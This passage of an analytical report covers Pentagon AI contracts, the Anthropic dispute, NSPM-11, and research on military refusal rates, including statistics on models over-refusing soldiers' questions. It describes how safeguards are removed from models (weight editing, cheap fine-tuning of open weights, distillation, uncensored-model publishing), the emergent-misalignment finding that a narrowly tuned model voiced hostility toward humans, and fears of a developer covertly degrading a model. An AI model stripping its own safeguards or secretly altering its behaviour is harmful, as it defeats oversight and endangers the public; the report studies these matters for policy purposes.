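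| xAI, through SpaceX | Lawful operational use | Nothing public | Pentagon announcement |
| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection | Lawful operational use | Nothing public | Pentagon announcement |

The Decoder presumes that the other seven companies accepted the same usage terms as OpenAI, but nobody has confirmed it. Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reports that an unnamed contractor said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. The terms may well differ between companies. Several of the eight mainly sell chips or cloud computing, so the clause matters less for them than for a company that supplies its own model.

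OpenAI's agreement is the hardest to judge. OpenAI said that it had better guarantees than earlier agreements, including Anthropic's original contract, and that its limits were easier to enforce. The claim about enforcement has some merit, because Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude Gov or stop the model from answering. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an American strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. A supplier that runs the model in its own cloud service, with its own filters and staff, should have a better chance of noticing a forbidden use. But the filters help only if OpenAI can use them to block something the Department considers lawful, and it is unclear from the published statements whether it can.

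Critics doubted the wording of the limits. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) in March that he was "not confident in the language at all". Carson was hardly neutral, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. OpenAI's published limit covered "intentional" surveillance of Americans, and a former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI thought that this word would excuse a great deal. An agency that collects Americans' messages while looking for foreigners could say that it had not intended to collect them.

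If OpenAI's description of its contract is accurate, the Pentagon accepted bans on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons, which is roughly what it had refused to give Anthropic on the same day. OpenAI's limits may be weaker than they sound, perhaps because they restate existing law, or the Pentagon may have objected to Anthropic more than to its terms. Michael's friendly email of 4 March supports the second explanation, though both could be true. OpenAI also said it had asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company. Equal terms would have removed the incentive to compete for military sales by offering weaker safeguards than a rival.

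Google's reported duty to help adjust safety settings would go further than an "any lawful use" clause. That clause gives a customer permission but does not change what a model refuses, while Google's duty would require it to make its model refuse fewer requests. If the reports are right, this would be the most important of these contract terms, but the reports rest on a confidential agreement.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

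Contract records that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit give firmer evidence that the Pentagon wanted models that refused fewer requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported in September that an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 contract, numbered P00003, contained a clause seeking a version of the company's technology with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version numbered P00003.

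OpenAI denied ever accepting the clause. Its spokesperson said the document seemed to be an earlier draft from the Department, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the Department had agreed to remove it. The lawsuit had sought only final, executed contracts, and none of the documents the government released was marked as a draft.

The government's account changed within a day. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the journalists to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official then suggested in an interview that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the real contract. The Pentagon eventually joined OpenAI in saying that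 the government had released drafts by mistake.

OpenAI may be telling the truth. Government offices sometimes release the wrong file, and OpenAI's denial was specific enough that a signed contract contradicting it would be embarrassing. The lawyer's first answer counts against OpenAI's account, since lawyers are usually careful about what they confirm during a case. Only the executed contract would settle the matter. But nobody disputes that the Department made the request, since OpenAI says it turned the request down. The 6 February signature dates the negotiation to three weeks before the break with Anthropic, so the Pentagon was already trying to reduce refusals while it still had four suppliers to choose from.

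Military customers have a practical reason to ask for fewer restrictions. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude and found that it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, which didn't require changing any usage policy. Soldiers ask about explosives and targets as routinely as epidemiologists ask about pathogens, so a model trained to serve the public will probably refuse their questions often unless somebody retrains it.

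"Minimal" is still a strange target for refusals because, without a list of tasks, it covers every request, including illegal ones. A contract could instead set a low refusal rate for a stated list of legitimate military tasks, which a tester could then check. However, much of the document is redacted, and the hidden text may narrow the clause.

The Intercept's companion article covers more than 400 pages of records on the contracts with all four companies. Under the 2025 agreements, each company promised to supply software, brief the Pentagon on how its models perform and what future models might do, forecast the risks, and provide staff for simulated crises. In return, the Pentagon could share its own test data and brief the companies on missions and threats. All four contracts describe "iterative refinement" of the models for fields that include intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and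 autonomous systems. A supplier working this closely with a customer will soon learn which refusals get in the customer's way, and can remove them even if the contract has no clause on refusal rates.

Anthropic signed this language too. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the contracts cast doubt on the companies' supposed limits, because the companies had agreed to work on "autonomous systems" before they announced red lines on autonomous weapons. The phrase could also cover a supply drone or a program that patches computers, so the contracts do not prove that Anthropic or OpenAI broke their own rules. The contracts show that a company can take on a lot of military work while keeping two prohibitions.

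OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February lets the company place engineers with military units, including combat commands, to help staff use the system. It also has a fully redacted section on "System Oversight". The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received on Google and xAI, but that difference may mean very little because it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts.

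### NSPM-11 and the supplier's power to change a model

In June 2026 the White House shifted its focus from suppliers' usage restrictions to their control over the systems. Its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American personnel depend on. They must also ensure that no company can "materially modify" such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can do this through contract clauses "or other means".

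The memorandum also requires the heads of the relevant agencies to terminate, as far as the law permits, contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct at odds with the policy. This extends to subcontractors. An agency can grant an exception of up to a year where national security requires it, but must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. One refusal to sign a clause would not obviously amount to a repeated pattern, but an agency that wanted to drop a supplier could readily argue that it did.

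NSPM-11 does not mention usage policies, and its text does not prohibit trained refusals. A refusal already in the model when the government tests and accepts it is not a later modification. But the memorandum takes away much of the supplier's freedom to change a hosted model's safeguards after release. If OpenAI discovered that an agency was using its model for something the contract excludes, it could ask the agency to stop, but it could not materially tighten a filter without the government's approval. Before NSPM-11, OpenAI said that it keeps its safety systems working as it thinks best, but it is hard to see how the company could keep full control of them now.

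The rule also gives an advantage to models that the government can run itself. The memorandum allows agencies to adapt open-source AI, and no developer can switch off an open-weight model once a customer has a copy. A company that offers to install its model on the customer's computers and give up all access satisfies the policy more easily than one that insists on monitoring how customers use its model.

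A Council on Foreign Relations analysis interprets NSPM-11 as banning "kill switches" on penalty of losing contracts, and argues that the government uses such terms because it cannot build leading models itself. The privacy group EPIC is more hostile in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), arguing that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum does prohibit agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for this, but it adds no outside body to check compliance.

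Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June. A week later the government imposed its export controls on Fable 5. Officials wanted tighter safeguards on the model the public used and less supplier control over the one the government used. These positions are consistent if one trusts the government more than the public with a powerful model. Together, they mean government pressure can tighten safeguards on one of a company's products while loosening them on another.

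### The government's case

The argument from democratic authority is the stronger part of the government's case. Voters choose a president and a Congress, Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, and officers who break those laws can go to prison. Voters had no say in Anthropic's usage policy, which the company can rewrite whenever it likes. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". People who like the company's two limits might object if another supplier's policy forbade helping to defend an ally.

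The Pentagon also denied wanting the uses that Anthropic prohibited. The radio station WFMD quoted its spokesperson, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. On this account, the dispute was over who decides which uses to allow. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. It objects to a supplier that takes on critical work and then keeps control over which lawful uses to allow.

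The government's other argument is that a unit that has built its planning around Claude could be in serious danger if the model stopped working or started refusing during an attack. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He later said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If his account is accurate, his alarm is easy to understand, because nobody can run an air defence system that way.

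Government lawyers later added that Anthropic could secretly alter a model's behaviour before delivering it. Two of the three appeals judges who heard the case in May took this kind of worry seriously. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box". The worry became more credible in June, when Anthropic added hidden safeguards to Fable 5. Although Fable 5 is a commercial product and the company gave notice of the safeguards, they showed that a developer can make a model worse at chosen tasks without the user noticing.

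### The replies

Lin found that the evidence did not support much of the argument about sabotage. Anthropic delivers a fixed model to the Department or its contractor and cannot then access it, alter it, shut it down or see the prompts. Cloud providers and the Department test each new version before anyone uses it in operations. In court, the government backed away from the claim that Anthropic had such access, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The government was left with its distrust of Anthropic in particular, which officials based largely on the company's statements to the press.

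The concession also makes the Department's choice of replacement harder to explain. OpenAI runs its model in the cloud, with its own filters and staff, so it has more opportunity to interfere in an operation than Anthropic had. If the danger came from a supplier's technical power over the model, switching to OpenAI increased it.

The argument from democratic authority is stronger, but it assumes that the law settles what the military may do with AI. On surveillance, Amodei complained that Congress wrote the existing rules before software could combine millions of people's scattered records into a profile of each person. On weapons, the main American rule is the Defense Department's own Directive 3000.09, which NSPM-11 requires Hegseth to revise within 90 days and review every year. "Any lawful use" therefore has no fixed meaning. When the Department relaxes its directive, it also widens what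 every supplier with such a clause has agreed to, without needing approval from Congress or the supplier.

Refusing to sell is also different from vetoing military policy, which a company could do only if nobody else sold anything comparable. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Department to another supplier, and the Department had a new agreement within hours. The government's case supports buying from another company, but it is a poor reason to forbid every military contractor from doing business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the armed forces.

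### Two rulings that point in opposite directions

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had used two laws. Lin's case, in California, concerned a defence procurement statute that defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. She temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment's protection of speech, and had not given it a chance to respond first. She also found that the statute did not allow Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. The Department remained free to choose another supplier.

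The second case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. On 8 April, the judges refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchasing during a war. Foretek (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that the Department reviewed the designation and reaffirmed it on 3 June.

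On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Department had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk covered by the law. Lin had found the label baseless a month earlier. The rulings differed because the majority was applying a different law and was much more willing than Lin to defer to the Department's judgement about security.

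The Department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors build for it, while Lin's ruling removes the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in the petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the majority gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without requiring any evidence of hostility. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary for key terms when Congress's own words show that it had different threats in mind.

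The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, but a rehearing is plausible because the stakes for other suppliers are high. The technology trade association CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), warns that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. If the ruling stands, any supplier that asks the Pentagon for limits beyond the law will have to consider that officials could treat the request itself as a sign of danger.

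## Models tuned to refuse soldiers less often

Even under an "any lawful use" clause, a model may refuse to tell a soldier how insurgents hide roadside bombs until someone changes the model or the software around it. One company that builds models for soldiers has measured how often ordinary models refuse such questions and the drawbacks of suppressing those refusals.

### Ways to adapt a model for an armed force

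The cheapest change is to remove a filter, though this only helps with requests that the filter was blocking.

A supplier can also change the standing instructions that a model receives before each user's request. For example, the supplier might tell the model that its users are soldiers and that questions about weapons are part of their work. This also takes little effort, but it is unreliable. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that telling a model about a user's legal authority could increase refusals, and mentioning military authority might have the same effect.

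A developer can change the model more deeply by altering its weights, either by fine-tuning it on examples that fully answer soldiers' questions or by editing the weights directly to weaken its tendency to refuse.

The most expensive option is to build a model without ever teaching it to refuse. The developer starts from a model with little or no safety training and leaves examples of refusals out of the later stages of training. Nobody can restore refusals in such a model by changing a setting, because it never learned them.

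These changes differ in how precisely they can target military work. A supplier can remove a weapons filter and keep one for child abuse material, but a general edit to make the model refuse less often affects refusals in both areas.

### What happened when veterans wrote the questions

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) published what they believe is the first test of how often models refuse military questions. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells models to the military, so they have a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models serve soldiers badly.

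US Army veterans, led by one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without help from AI. They aimed for questions that soldiers often ask and that a model was likely to refuse. The researchers tested 31 public models and three military ones on them.

They first used a program to search each reply for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, a second AI model classified the reply as a refusal for safety or policy reasons, a deflection that changed the subject or was too general to be useful, or an admission that the model didn't know. Blank replies had their own category, because they probably came from a filter outside the model. Everything else counted as an answer.

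The table shows selected results. It omits replies in which a model said it lacked the knowledge, which were under 1% for each model listed.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public models** | | | | |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
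| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6% | 83.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.5% | 87.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| **EdgeRunner's military models** | | | | |
| EdgeRunner 20B, refusals suppressed | 69.5% | 29.0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| EdgeRunner Medium | 63.7% | 33.8% | 2.1% | 0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0% | 96.7% | 0.3% | 0% |

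Only three of the 31 public models answered more than half the questions. The six from OpenAI answered between 1.5% and 12.5%, which may help explain why, as Biddle reported, the Pentagon wanted "minimal refusal rates" from that company. Claude answered more questions than its strict reputation would suggest, and Sonnet 4.5 returned blank responses to nearly a quarter of the questions it failed to answer. If the blanks came from a filter, Anthropic could probably remove many of them for a military customer without changing the model.

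The two Grok results come from the same model family, one with step-by-step reasoning switched on and the other with it off. The answer rate was more than three times as high with reasoning off. Someone setting up a military system could therefore greatly change how often it refuses by choosing a setting with no obvious connection to safeguards.

The veterans picked their questions to provoke refusals, so these rates don't show how often soldiers meet a refusal in a normal day's work. Small changes in the questions also affected the rates. When FitzGerald and colleagues had three AI models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions, GPT-4.1's answer rate rose from 12.5% to 47.3%. The ranking of the models stayed much the same, with correlations above 0.9 between the two sets.

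A third set was less realistic. It consisted of 1,047 questions that an OpenAI model wrote across 62 military categories. Some were impossible to answer, including one about the weaknesses of an unnamed aircraft carrier's electronic defences. Of the three sets, the company released only this one, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the main test.

The sorting method probably makes some models look better than they are, because it counts wrong replies as answers, along with vague ones that contain none of the listed phrases. Three AI judges agreed with each other at least 98.6% of the time, but the researchers had not yet compared the judges' decisions with people's.

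The biggest gap is that the veterans wrote only legitimate questions. FitzGerald and colleagues added none that a military model should refuse, and they did not measure harm. A model could therefore score 100% by learning what soldiers properly need or by answering every request, including one to help cover up a killing of prisoners. *RefusalBench* avoided this problem in biology by testing harmless and dangerous prompts together.

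### The cost of suppressing refusals

EdgeRunner 20B is a version of OpenAI's published gpt-oss-20b that EdgeRunner had already tuned for military work. That tuning barely changed how often the model refused, and both the original and the military version answered 3.0% of the veterans' questions. Training a model on military subjects evidently does not, by itself, make it refuse soldiers less often.

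The researchers then edited the model's weights to suppress refusals. Its answer rate rose from 3.0% to 69.5%, slightly above that of the best public model. Its scores on ten tests of military knowledge fell by an average of 2% in relative terms, equivalent to a drop from 50 to 49.

Other results from the same experiment look worse. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around popular misconceptions, the edited model's score fell by 13%. A milder edit, after which the model answered about half the veterans' questions, lowered the military scores by only 1.1% but already lowered the TruthfulQA score by 10.7%. Choosing a popular misconception on a test is different from lying to a commander, but an army that checked only the military scores would have missed the largest change.

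Reducing refusals further made the model less accurate. A version that answered 93% of the questions scored 14% lower on the military tests, and the losses were very uneven. Scores fell by 28% on human resources and 24% on the C-130 transport aircraft, but by only 4% on cybersecurity. Few models would refuse a question about army paperwork, so the edit was harming knowledge unrelated to refusals. When the researchers read through the failures, they found that the model's reasoning was as long as before but wrong more often, so a soldier reading one of those answers would have little reason to suspect it.

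The edit also weakened refusals well outside military work. FitzGerald and colleagues tested each version on a separate set of non-military prompts. The most lightly edited version refused 95% of them, the version with the 69.5% answer rate refused 57%, and the version that answered 93% of the soldiers' questions refused 10%. This is unsurprising, because the edit was designed to suppress refusals in general. But if a copy of a model altered this way for an artillery unit leaked, it would also give a stranger more of what its developer had meant to block.

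FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that editing is a stopgap, and that armed forces need models whose later training contains no examples of the unwanted refusals. They want "zero refusals" for closed military models. But they also say that developers should remove only the safety behaviours that stop soldiers from doing a mission, and keep many others, such as those covering harassment and the exposure of personal information. This narrower position is much easier to defend, and would require a test that includes both questions the model should answer and questions it should still decline.

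The case for removing military refusals is strongest where time is short. A medic or a bomb-disposal team cannot spend minutes rewording a question, and soldiers already work under orders and military law. But a model cannot reliably distinguish legitimate requests from illegitimate ones. Accounts get stolen, and some soldiers commit crimes. American soldiers must also disobey plainly unlawful orders, and a model trained never to refuse would lack even a crude version of that check.

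### Whether the effects could spread further

Losing some accuracy is a fairly ordinary side effect. Research on narrow fine-tuning has raised the stranger possibility that training a model to behave badly in one respect can make it behave badly in many others.

In the best-known experiment, described in *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it supplied code with security flaws and did not warn the user. Afterwards the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected group of questions unrelated to code. Some answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to those questions.

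Two comparisons in that study suggest that military tuning is less likely to have this effect. In one, the researchers kept the flawed code but had the user ask for it to teach a computer security class, and the broad misbehaviour disappeared. A training example that pairs a soldier's open question with a correct answer from an army manual is more like the security class than the hidden flaw, because the user wants the information and has a legitimate use for it.

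In the other comparison, Betley and colleagues used a model trained to accept harmful requests, which is closer to what a careless military developer might do. The model complied with more dangerous requests but showed much less of the general hostility. Removing a model's refusals therefore seems to be largely separate from making it malicious.

That is only indirect evidence, since none of these models had military training. The result might be different if a developer's examples rewarded deceiving or hurting people without any stated purpose, which some work on propaganda or targeting could resemble. EdgeRunner's results don't settle the question either, because the company edited weights directly instead of training on new examples. Its 17 tests of side effects covered knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, but not whether the model would deceive its user or act beyond its orders.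 For now, the evidence better supports the simpler worry that a model loosened for soldiers becomes less likely to refuse requests of any kind and somewhat less accurate.

### What suppliers disclose about their military versions

Nobody outside government can run the veterans' questions on the versions that American agencies use for classified work, so the public has to rely on the little that the suppliers choose to publish.

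Anthropic says this most directly in its announcement of Claude Gov, which lists among the improvements that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". An ordinary model may refuse to work with a document marked secret because it appears to be a leak, which would make the model useless to an intelligence analyst. Anthropic says that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but it gives no refusal rates and does not say whether the models also refuse less on other subjects, such as weapons.

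OpenAI has two military arrangements, and it describes them differently. It supplies ChatGPT Mil for unclassified work, and opened it to users on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) promised a custom version with safeguards in both the model and the platform, "supporting all lawful uses". OpenAI's head of government sales, Joe Larson, told Nextgov that it came with "clear safeguards" and "meaningful human judgment" (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). It is unclear from these statements whether the custom version refuses less than the public one.

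Fewer refusals may hardly matter for this product, because ordinary ChatGPT would rarely refuse the tasks described for it. OpenAI lists summarising policy, drafting procurement documents and writing internal reports. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a person familiar with OpenAI's work gave the example of filling out travel forms.

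Refusals matter more on the classified networks, where the work includes intelligence and operations, and OpenAI has been firmer there. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the company is not supplying "guardrails off" models or models without safety training, and that it is unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work. This rules out the most extreme adaptations but still allows many others. For example, OpenAI could truthfully say the same about a model that had safety training and was then trained further to answer soldiers' questions.

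OpenAI also claimed that other AI laboratories had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" in national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It named no laboratories and gave no evidence. OpenAI was responding to criticism of an agreement it had signed the day before, so it had good reason to present its rivals as laxer. If the claim is true, suppliers had already been loosening military models out of public view. A rival would struggle to disprove the claim, even if it were false, without revealing how its own classified model behaves.

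Grok for Government joined GenAI.mil under the name Starshield AI on the same day as ChatGPT Mil. Until then the platform had offered only Google's Gemini, although xAI's *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025) had announced Grok's selection the previous December. The announcement also promised a family of "government-optimized" models for classified operations, and xAI (2025) had earlier advertised custom models for national security customers. xAI did not explain what the optimisation changes. The Department of War describes Grok's reasoning modes, security rating and use in market research and logistics, but does not mention refusals or safeguards.

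By then more than 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil. A platform with that many users needs some protection against misuse by them, so it would be useful to the Pentagon as well as the public to know how often a model refuses requests in stated categories. A supplier could publish those rates without exposing secrets.

### Chinese military use of published models

A foreign army can adapt an open-weight model without involving its developer. Reuters reported in November 2024 that six Chinese researchers had used an early version of Meta's Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool intended to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions (The Japan Times, 2024). Some of the researchers were from two institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

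ChatBIT's developers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 dialogue records. They said that general models invented facts about military subjects, and they presented ChatBIT as a remedy. The case is therefore good evidence that a foreign military can retrain a Western model for its own purposes, but weak evidence that refusals had been an obstacle.

Meta's terms prohibited military use. According to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*, Meta said ChatBIT broke those terms but has only limited control over a model it has published. Within days of the Reuters report, Meta was allowing American military contractors to use Llama. Fortune (2024) called the timing "slightly awkward", since the contractors could now do roughly what the Chinese researchers had done without permission. There is no evidence that ChatBIT caused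 the change, but the old rule restrained only users willing to obey it, which made it hard to defend to an American customer. Fortune also doubted that ChatBIT mattered much militarily, because the Llama model behind it was a year old and far from the best available.

ChatBIT was probably not an isolated project. In June 2025, the security company Recorded Future judged in *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA and China's defence industry had "very likely" used a mix of proprietary and open-source language models, and were probably prioritising versions fine-tuned for intelligence work.

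Since then Chinese buyers have shown a clear interest in domestic models. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found that the PLA explicitly requested tools based on DeepSeek in dozens of procurement documents over six months. That is a small number on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day, and much of the use they describe was still at an early stage. DeepSeek R1 also answered more questions than any other public model in EdgeRunner's test. If those results, which came from English questions by American veterans, carry over to Chinese, a PLA developer who starts from R1 has fewer refusals to remove than one who starts from OpenAI's published models.

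Developers can also get around a hosted model's safeguards by copying the model through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. Cheung points out in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* that the copy may not keep the original's safeguards.

The Chinese debate gives little support to an argument that an American official could make from this evidence, that US forces will be at a disadvantage if their models refuse and China's do not. Military researchers whom Cheung and Lau cite complain that DeepSeek's performance is inconsistent under network stress, that parts of its open-source software could expose code or leak data, and that one version sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. They ask for more testing and for people to keep authority over the system. None of their complaints is about refusals, perhaps because the developers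 had already removed them or because the models rarely refused to begin with.

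## Safeguard removal from published model weights

The researchers who built ChatBIT could retrain Llama without asking Meta, and anyone else who downloads a published model can do the same. Most of those who do are civilians. Hobbyists and small firms remove the refusals from published models and share the results, usually called uncensored models, for free. A user whose request is refused by a hosted provider can therefore turn to one of these models as well as to a commercial rival.

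### Why the developer loses control, and what removal costs

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently gives up control of a model by publishing its weights, and that the model's trained refusals are often easy to reverse. This is because safety training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place. A model trained to decline questions about poisons still contains the chemistry it learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to protect published models, cites an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them. Removing the wrapper to recover a capability takes far less work than teaching the model the subject.

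In the same study, O'Brien and colleagues trained their own models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). They then attacked these models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens, about one for every 1,800 used in the original training. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly a hundred dollars to rent. At 10,000 steps, it was unusually long. Most removals need much less fine-tuning, and earlier attempts to harden models against tampering consistently failed within several hundred steps.

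Larger models cost more to modify, but they also cost more to train. Even if removing a leading model's safeguards cost a thousand times as much as this attack, the total would be about $100,000, compared with hundreds of millions of dollars to develop such a model from scratch. Removing safeguards can also reduce a model's quality. EdgeRunner found that its edited military model lost accuracy on subjects unrelated to refusals.

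### The supply of uncensored models

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the security research firm 10a Labs (2026) surveyed models published on Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site, between January 2024 and early March 2026. Its staff searched with dozens of keywords, some Chinese and Japanese, and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. GPT-5 classed 3,471 as original uncensored models, whose safety behaviour someone had deliberately changed. It classed another 8,164 as repackaged copies, compressed or converted to run on ordinary computers. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so both totals are approximate.

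The people who make uncensored models and the people who repackage them are mostly different. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of those published only one. Repackaging is much more concentrated, and three accounts made 52% of the copies. Deleting an original therefore achieves little, because on average it already has more than two copies under other people's names. Hugging Face could probably slow the spread by acting against a few large repackagers, but it would also remove many harmless models, because one of the three converts models of every kind and only 6% of its output is uncensored.

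Output rose sharply after November 2025, when a free program automated work that had required a good understanding of a model's internals. People published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the program appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The program accounts for a little over half of the new models. Other methods produced the remaining roughly 150 a month, which is also well above the old rate, so automation explains most of the increase but probably not all of it.

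A larger supply of uncensored models doesn't necessarily mean more people use them. 10a Labs also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that run on an uncensored model or recommend one. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. That growth began in mid-2025, months before the automated program existed and at about the time a popular model library made uncensored models very easy to install. One family of uncensored models powers 30% of the applications. Developers seem to pick whatever is easiest to install, and many of the newer models may have hardly any users.

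The survey classed 411 of the applications, a quarter, as explicitly malicious. That category covers hacking, fraud and malicious software, but also any content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards, which is a loose test. Only nine applications were dedicated malware generators. The survey called the other three quarters ambiguous, and they include general chatbots and programs that process documents. A lawyer who needs summaries of violent crime reports, for example, has a good reason to want a model that never refuses. Most of the applications also look small, with an average of about seven stars each, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again.

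"Uncensored" models still fail to comply with some unsafe requests. Sokhansanj (2025), whom 10a Labs cites, found that they complied with 74.1% of such requests.

The models that people modify have changed too. In the first quarter of 2024, Chinese models were the starting point for 1% of new uncensored repositories. Their share reached 55% in the second quarter of 2025 and has since moved between 43% and 51%. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 80% of the Chinese total, and Meta's Llama accounts for 52% of the Western total. 10a Labs suggests that people modify Chinese models because they modify whatever is widely available, and Qwen models are easy to obtain. Weak safeguards would not explain this well, since people have little reason to modify a model that already complies.

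### Why an earlier study counted three times as many

A year before the survey, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 11,598 uncensored models on the same site. The researchers identified them by tracing the models' origins instead of searching for keywords. Starting from 1,218 models they had already labelled, they mapped how 17,104 models were derived from one another and from particular training datasets. A program then inferred which of the others lacked safeguards. The researchers tested a random sample of 84 models that the program had identified, and all were uncensored.

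The gap between 11,598 and 3,471 comes mostly from what each study counted. Lin and colleagues counted any model without proper safeguards, whatever the reason. Their count included compressed copies, merged models (made by combining the weights of several others), and base models that had never had safeguards. The most popular model on their list, with more than 19 million downloads, was an ordinary pretrained model from the French company Mistral, with nothing removed.

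The later survey's originals, copies and merged models total 12,182, close to the earlier total. The match is partly coincidence, because the two studies covered different periods and only the earlier one deliberately counted base models, so it is not evidence that the supply stayed constant. The figure of 3,471 is more useful for understanding competition over safeguards, because each of those models reflects someone's decision to remove refusals.

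### Venice.ai and the sale of low refusal rates

Most people who make uncensored versions of published models give them away, but Venice.ai sells access to them. According to 10a Labs, the company offers 144 models through one service. Some are mainstream, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and others are explicitly sold as uncensored. Venice.ai commissioned a well-known maker of uncensored models to adapt one of Mistral's published models, and reports that the result refuses 2.2% of the time on the company's own test. Its main uncensored model costs $0.20 per million input tokens, and a version for role play costs $0.50.

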